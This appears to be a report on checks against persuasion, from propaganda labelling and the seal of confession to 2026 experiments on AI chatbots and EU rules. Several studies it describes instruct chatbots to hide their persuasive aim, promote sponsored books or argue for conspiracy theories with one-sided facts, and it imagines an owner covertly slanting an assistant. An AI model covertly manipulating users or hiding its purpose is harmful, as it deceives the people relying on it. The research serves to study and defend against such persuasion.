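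The Supreme Court upheld the labelling rule in 1987. Barry Keene, a California state senator, wanted to show three Canadian films about acid rain and nuclear war, and objected that the law classed them as "political propaganda". The court ruled that he was still free to show them and to add his own explanation. Enforcement was rare, and the Justice Department's inspector general found only seven criminal cases between 1966 and 2015.

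Disclosure can fail when the people passing a message on don't mention its source. In 2004 the American health department made short films about a new law on Medicare, the government health scheme for older people. They looked like news reports, and the English versions ended with a woman employed by a government contractor saying, "In Washington, I'm Karen Ryan reporting." The department told television stations where the films came from, but didn't tell viewers in the films themselves. Between 78% and 100% of stations were thought to use video news releases like these in some form, according to the Justice Department's *Expenditure of Appropriated Funds for Informational Video News Releases* (2004).

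The GAO called the films covert propaganda. The Justice Department disagreed, and Congress responded in 2005 by requiring such stories to identify the agency behind them. That year the GAO also found that the Education Department had broken the law by paying a commentator, Armstrong Williams, to promote its policies. *GAO Restates Criticism of Agency's Publicity Efforts* (Davis, 2006) reported that the department rejected this finding as well.

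There is some experimental evidence that disclosure changes what people believe. In a 2020 study, Jack Nassetta and Kimberly Gross added labels to videos from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, and found that the labels could weaken the videos' effect if people noticed them. This fits the finding that readers discount predictable newspaper endorsements. But knowing who owns a channel doesn't tell viewers which of its reports are slanted, and labeling the 2026 government advertisements didn't make them less partisan.

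### What a confessor owed the penitent

The seal of confession, the priest's duty to keep confessions secret, also came to limit how superiors could use confessions they had heard themselves. In 1593 Pope Clement VIII forbade the heads of religious orders to use anything they had learned from confession in governing their members. Modern church law applies this rule to anyone in authority. It also bars a confessor from using what he has heard against the person who confessed, even if nobody else could learn what was said.

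Courts have sometimes respected a priest's duty to keep confessions secret. In 1813 a New York priest, Anthony Kohlmann, refused to say who had given him stolen goods to return, because he had learned it in confession. The court let him stay silent. His case shows that the rule could withstand pressure from the state, but nobody can know how many secrets priests quietly passed on. The rule also didn't limit what a priest taught. He could use a penitent's doubts to argue with that person more effectively, since that was part of his job.

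The Church developed one way of policing what priests said in private. In 1622 Pope Gregory XV extended to the whole Church a procedure against priests who used confession to make sexual advances. If a penitent mentioned such an advance to another confessor, that confessor had to tell the penitent to report it. Inquisition records contain hundreds of cases, but they can't show how many priests the rule deterred or how many victims stayed silent.

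### What the checks depended on

| Check | What it restrained | What it depended on | Evidence of an effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of American state churches | A state's power to favour one church | Rival churches | Membership rose, but the cause is disputed |
| Withdrawal from religious lessons | A school's hold on pupils | A lesson parents could identify, and an alternative | Measured in West Germany |
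| Catholic opposition to the Nazis | A party's campaign | Priests, and another party to vote for | Measured, with some doubt about cause |
| American ban on propaganda spending | Government messages | Public messages that someone could report | None measured |
| Smith-Mundt Act | Messages intended for foreigners | National borders | None measured |
| German broadcasting councils | Government control of stations | Independent people on the councils | None measured |
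| Ownership limits | One company's reach | Audiences that regulators could count | Only indirect: owners change content |
| Fairness Doctrine | One-sided broadcasting | Public broadcasts and scarce licences | Suggestive in the case of smoking |
| Registration and sponsorship rules | Hidden sources | A label that people notice | Some from experiments |
| Seal of confession | Use of private disclosures | Priests' obedience | None measured |

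The checks on persuasion with the best evidence gave people something else to hear or do, such as an ethics class, a priest's warning or an anti-smoking message. The evidence for these checks may be better partly because they varied from place to place, which makes them easier to study than a national ban on propaganda, so checks whose effects weren't measured may also have worked.

National borders did little to limit persuaders once messages could cross them easily. This happened well before the internet: Germans listened to foreign radio during the Second World War. Borders had protected governments from outside criticism as well as citizens from foreign propaganda, so listeners weren't always worse off when foreign messages got through.

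Human intermediaries could act as a check because they were free to refuse, as German teachers can refuse to give religious lessons. The television stations that broadcast Karen Ryan's reports were also free to refuse, but they used the reports because doing so saved money.

Most of the other checks needed an outsider to see or hear the message. Only the rules for confession, among those in the table and the texts around them, dealt with a conversation between two people, and the 1622 procedure relied on the penitent to report what had happened. A woman whose confessor propositioned her knew he had done something wrong, but the user of a subtly slanted assistant may never know there is anything to report.

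## Tests and laws: which limits work on AI assistants

Telling people what instructions a chatbot is following can halve its effect on their opinions, while telling them that it is an AI barely changes that effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested both kinds of disclosure on 1,500 British adults in the last week of July 2026. All of them talked to the same chatbot, which used a GPT-5.6 model and argued for one of 60 policies. Its prompt was the fact-heavy one that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues, and included an instruction to hide that it was trying to persuade them.

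About a third of the participants saw no label. Another third saw an "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner throughout it, both based on the EU's design. For the rest, the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label, 13.1 points with the label alone and 6.3 points with the instructions added.

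The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. In every group, at least 98% knew they had talked to an AI, and 30% of those who saw no label later remembered seeing one. People who had read the instructions argued back more and rated the chatbot about five points colder. They didn't leave early, but everyone had to complete two exchanges. Outside an experiment, some would have closed the window at once.

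The experiment can't separate the effect of learning the chatbot's aim from the effect of learning that it was told to hide that aim. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also presented the chat to all participants as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so even the unlabelled group had a clue to its purpose. Users of an everyday assistant have no such clue, so finding out about a slant might affect them more.

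### Warnings

Disclosing an assistant's instructions works only if its owner reports them honestly, but a school, newspaper or regulator can give a general warning without the owner's help. Orchinik and Rand (2026, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*) ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a model that was trying to change their views. Some first read a short message explaining that companies' models can be "prompted" to persuade and may emphasise one side of an issue. The message reduced the change in people's views by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%. It didn't measurably lower their trust in AI in general.

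The true reduction may be larger. The AI nearly always argued against the participant's starting view, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again. Some of the unwarned group's average shift of 8.4 points may therefore have come from this tendency rather than from persuasion, and no warning could have prevented that part.

In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the AI would take. Their views moved 3.5 points less than those of unwarned participants, compared with 3.2 points less for people who read only the general warning. The difference is negligible, which suggests that people mostly need to know that an AI may be trying to persuade them, and that the details add little.

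But everyone read the warning moments before a conversation that was in fact one-sided. Someone who sees the same message every day may stop noticing it. Orchinik and Rand also didn't test the warning on an assistant that gave balanced advice. If the warning made people discount sound medical advice by half, it would do more harm than good.

The evidence for longer training is weaker. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had some Americans play a language model going through training, while others watched a video on the history of AI. All 274 then interacted with an AI that asked for a donation, tried to get money out of them or recommended a hotel. The game lowered the AI's odds of success by 42%, but the range of uncertainty is 4% to 65%. The AI also had somewhat less success when raising money for Save the Children, so the game may have made people more resistant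 to good causes too.

Software can also warn people during a conversation. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, built a browser program, separate from the assistant, that monitors the conversation and alerts the user to flattery, brand promotion and similar tactics. Participants followed 71.7% of the slanted recommendations without the program and 53.7% with immediate alerts. Briefing people beforehand didn't clearly help, and neither did making them write a response to each alert. These comparisons are rough because the study had only 150 people in five groups. Although the alerts changed what some participants did, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message.

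The main evidence that disclosure doesn't work comes from a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) randomly designated a fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored and had 2,012 people choose a book. A sponsored book was chosen by 22.4% of people using an ordinary search page that ranked those books higher, and by 61.2% of people using a chatbot that promoted them. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label to the chatbot lowered its figure only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The margin of error allows for a drop of up to about 12 points, which is still far short of the halving in the political experiments.

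The difference may arise because a sponsored book can still be a good book. A shopper who learns that a seller paid for a recommendation has little reason to reject a novel that sounds enjoyable, while a voter who learns that a chatbot was instructed to support a policy has reason to doubt its whole case. Shoppers are also used to seeing the word "Sponsored" on search pages, and many have learned to ignore it.

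In the same experiment, when Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to hide its aim, 40.7% of people chose a sponsored book. That was 18 points more than with the search page, compared with a 39-point lead for the openly pushy chatbot. Hiding the promotion therefore cut the chatbot's lead by about half. But it was also hard to detect, as participants scored below 10% on a measure of whether they could identify the promoted books.

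### Telling the model to be accurate

An owner can also limit persuasion by changing what the model will say. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that the 11 September attacks were an inside job. An AI then argued for or against the theory. The table gives the average change in belief on a 100-point scale.

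| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

Without an instruction to use only accurate arguments, GPT-4o's true case had no consistent advantage over its false one, and people rated its arguments as stronger when it was misleading them. Its ordinary safeguards made almost no difference. Adding that one instruction removed nearly two thirds of the false case's effect and left the true case about as persuasive as before.

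The instruction worked partly because GPT-4o didn't promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. When it did promote the theory, it still had about 64% of its usual effect. Most of its claims were true, but it picked suggestive facts and left out the context that explained them. Even in the most accurate quarter of these conversations, belief in the theory rose by about five points.

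This kind of one-sided truth is a bigger problem in politics than with conspiracy theories. Few facts can be used to argue that the moon landing was faked, but there are plenty for each side of the rent control debate, so an accurate assistant could still favour one side in every answer. Hackenburg and colleagues had already found that telling a model to invent claims didn't make it more convincing, so an owner who wants to promote a policy would lose little persuasive power by keeping the assistant accurate.

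Correction worked better than many people would expect. After the AI had made the false case, Costello and colleagues told participants that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19 points, to about six points below its level before the first conversation. But the correction came within minutes, from a system that had the transcript, and fact-checkers normally have neither advantage.

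GPT-5.2, which isn't in the table, mostly refused to promote the theories. In 62.5% of conversations it argued against them despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points on average. This is good evidence that a company can train a model to resist an outside operator who wants it to mislead people. Such training gives much less protection against the company itself, which could train the next model differently.

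### What the law covers in late 2026

Suppose a woman in Lyon asks her AI assistant whether a pension reform is a good idea. The assistant's owner has told it to favour the reform, so it gives her an accurate but one-sided answer. The EU has the most detailed law on AI manipulation, but most of it would not help her.

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list four conditions that must all hold. A company or person must be selling, supplying or using the system. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make one they otherwise wouldn't have. The decision must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. Nobody has to intend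 the manipulation. The Commission gives messages tailored to a person's data or weaknesses as an example. Fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The last condition is the obstacle in the Lyon case. The Commission is mainly concerned with physical, psychological and financial harms, such as those caused by a chatbot that encourages suicide or sells fraudulent products. Changing someone's mind about pensions doesn't obviously harm her. The Commission also exempts "lawful persuasion", which it describes as open about its aims. That exemption wouldn't cover a hidden slant, but a regulator would still have to prove significant harm.

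Since 2 August 2026, the Act has also required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that a notice must be clear from the first interaction and can't be hidden in the terms of service. The Commission also warns that too many notices can cause "banner blindness". But the notice only has to disclose that the assistant is an AI, which the woman in Lyon already knows. The owner doesn't have to tell her about the assistant's instructions, which is the disclosure that worked in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

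The Commission goes further for AI agents that deal with other people on someone's behalf, saying they should disclose whom they are acting for. An agent sent by a political party to talk to voters would have to name the party. That would help people whom a campaign contacts, but not people who consult their own assistant.

AI systems meant to influence elections or voting fall into the Act's high-risk category, but the duties for that category don't apply yet. Even once they do, they may not cover a general-purpose assistant, since its stated purpose is to help with everything.

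The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, fits the experimental evidence better. Political advertisements must be labelled and name their sponsor, and people must be able to find out why they were targeted. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr consider it a better model than the AI Act's labels, but point out that it doesn't govern chatbots. A regulator might still treat a chatbot's answers as advertising if a party paid for them to be favourable, but a chatbot's owner promoting its own opinion has no sponsor to name.

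Data protection law addresses only part of the problem. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company usually needs explicit consent to process information about someone's political opinions. This makes it legally risky for an owner to infer users' politics from an assistant's accumulated memory and tailor arguments to them. But tailoring adds little persuasive power, and the consent rule doesn't stop an owner from giving everyone the same slant, because that doesn't require knowing anyone's politics.

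American rules on chatbots and elections come mostly from the states. Since 2019, California has banned people from using a bot to influence a vote while misleading voters about whether it is human. A bot that identifies itself complies, so the law doesn't apply to ChatGPT or Claude when they answer a voter's question. Since January 2026, Texas has banned AI systems designed to incite self-harm, violence or crime, but that law doesn't cover political advice either. Many other states restrict fake images and recordings of candidates. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law of this kind for violating free speech, and a state that tried to regulate an assistant's political opinions could expect a similar challenge.

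### The companies' own rules

AI companies' written rules on persuasion go further than the law in some respects. OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* told its models not to pursue their own agenda by steering users. It allowed them to write general political arguments, but not content meant to manipulate particular people or groups. Judging by the large British trials, this distinction restricts the less persuasive method and permits the more persuasive one, fact-heavy arguments written for everyone. The distinction is still understandable, since secretly exploiting someone's fears seems worse than making a case to everyone.

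OpenAI and Anthropic both test their models for political bias. In October 2025 OpenAI reported results from about 500 prompts on 100 topics and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to users showed signs of bias. The next month Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of requests. The two requests in each pair asked for similar help but took opposite political sides, and a Claude model judged whether both got equally good help. Claude Opus 4.1 passed on 95% of the pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, GPT-5 on 89% and Meta's Llama 4 on 66%.

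Grok's high score is compatible with Convovo's audit, in which a later version of Grok nearly always chose the Republican. A model can write equally good essays for both parties and still prefer one when forced to choose. Each company designed its own test and decided what counts as bias. Anthropic has released its test for others to run, which makes its results easier to check. Neither test used accounts with months of stored conversations.

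The companies disagree about whether persuasion is among the gravest risks. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed it as one of four risks that, if severe enough, would block a model's release. OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion under that framework. In April 2025 it removed the category and said it would deal with persuasion through investigations of misuse, its ban on using its products for political campaigning, and the *Model Spec*. Under the revised framework, no level of persuasiveness would block a release by itself.

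Google DeepMind did the opposite that September. It added harmful manipulation to its own framework, with a threshold for models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, at a severe scale. OpenAI has still agreed to assess the risk of harmful manipulation from its most advanced models, because it signed the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI.

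These frameworks mainly cover a model's dangerous abilities and how outsiders might misuse them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and note that most such efforts are still voluntary. An owner that wanted to slant its own assistant could rewrite its framework first. Anthropic has tried to address this in its 2026 constitution, which directs Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Given GPT-5.2's behaviour, a model could plausibly refuse such an order. But Anthropic trains Claude and writes the constitution, and a mild slant on pensions would fall well short of seizing power.

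### Audits, published prompts and portable memories

The most direct evidence is for publishing system prompts. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people a chatbot's actual instructions, its persuasive effect fell by half. But they put the instructions on a card that no participant could skip, whereas Anthropic and xAI have published their assistants' prompts on web pages that few users will visit. If 5% of users read a prompt and this halved the effect on them, the average effect would fall by only 2.5%.

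Publishing prompts may help more through journalists and programmers, who can spot a suspicious line and tell everyone else. This works only if the published prompt is complete, which was in doubt with Grok, and it can expose only a slant that comes from the prompt. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want disclosures of purpose to be binding and open to audit.

Outside audits have changed AI products. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis systems from three companies often misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test about a year later, all three companies had released new versions with error rates for these women that were 18 to 30 percentage points lower. Two companies that the first audit had not named still made many such errors. This is fairly good evidence that publicly naming a company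 makes it fix a problem.

Political slant is harder to fix through audits than errors in face analysis, because political questions, such as those about pensions, often have no right answer. Auditors could still check whether an assistant follows its published rules, but they would need access to past versions of the model and its prompts, and to test accounts with realistic memories. No study has yet measured whether audits make assistants less persuasive or less slanted.

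The argument for letting users move an assistant's memory to a rival is that they can't easily leave an assistant that knows them well. EU law already lets people get a copy of the data they have given a company, in a format that another company's software can read. According to European regulators, this covers what people typed and records of how they used a service, but not conclusions the company drew about them. A user could therefore take her chats, but perhaps not the description of her that ChatGPT wrote from them. Anthropic offers a simpler method: users ask their old assistant to list what it remembers and paste the answer into Claude, though the list may be incomplete.

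Portability has worked in other markets. From 1993, American businesses could keep their toll-free numbers when they changed telephone company, and the economist Brian Viard found that AT&T then lowered its prices. But few users would notice a slanted answer the way customers notice a high phone bill. Moving an assistant's memory also gives the new company everything the old one knew about the user. Nobody has tested whether portable memory affects how persuasive assistants are.

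A user who only wants to check an answer can put the same question to a rival assistant without moving her memory or telling it anything about herself. Costello and colleagues' corrections suggest that a second conversation can undo the effect of the first, although their second AI was given the exact claims to rebut. An experiment in which people simply ask two assistants, one of them slanted, would be cheap to run.
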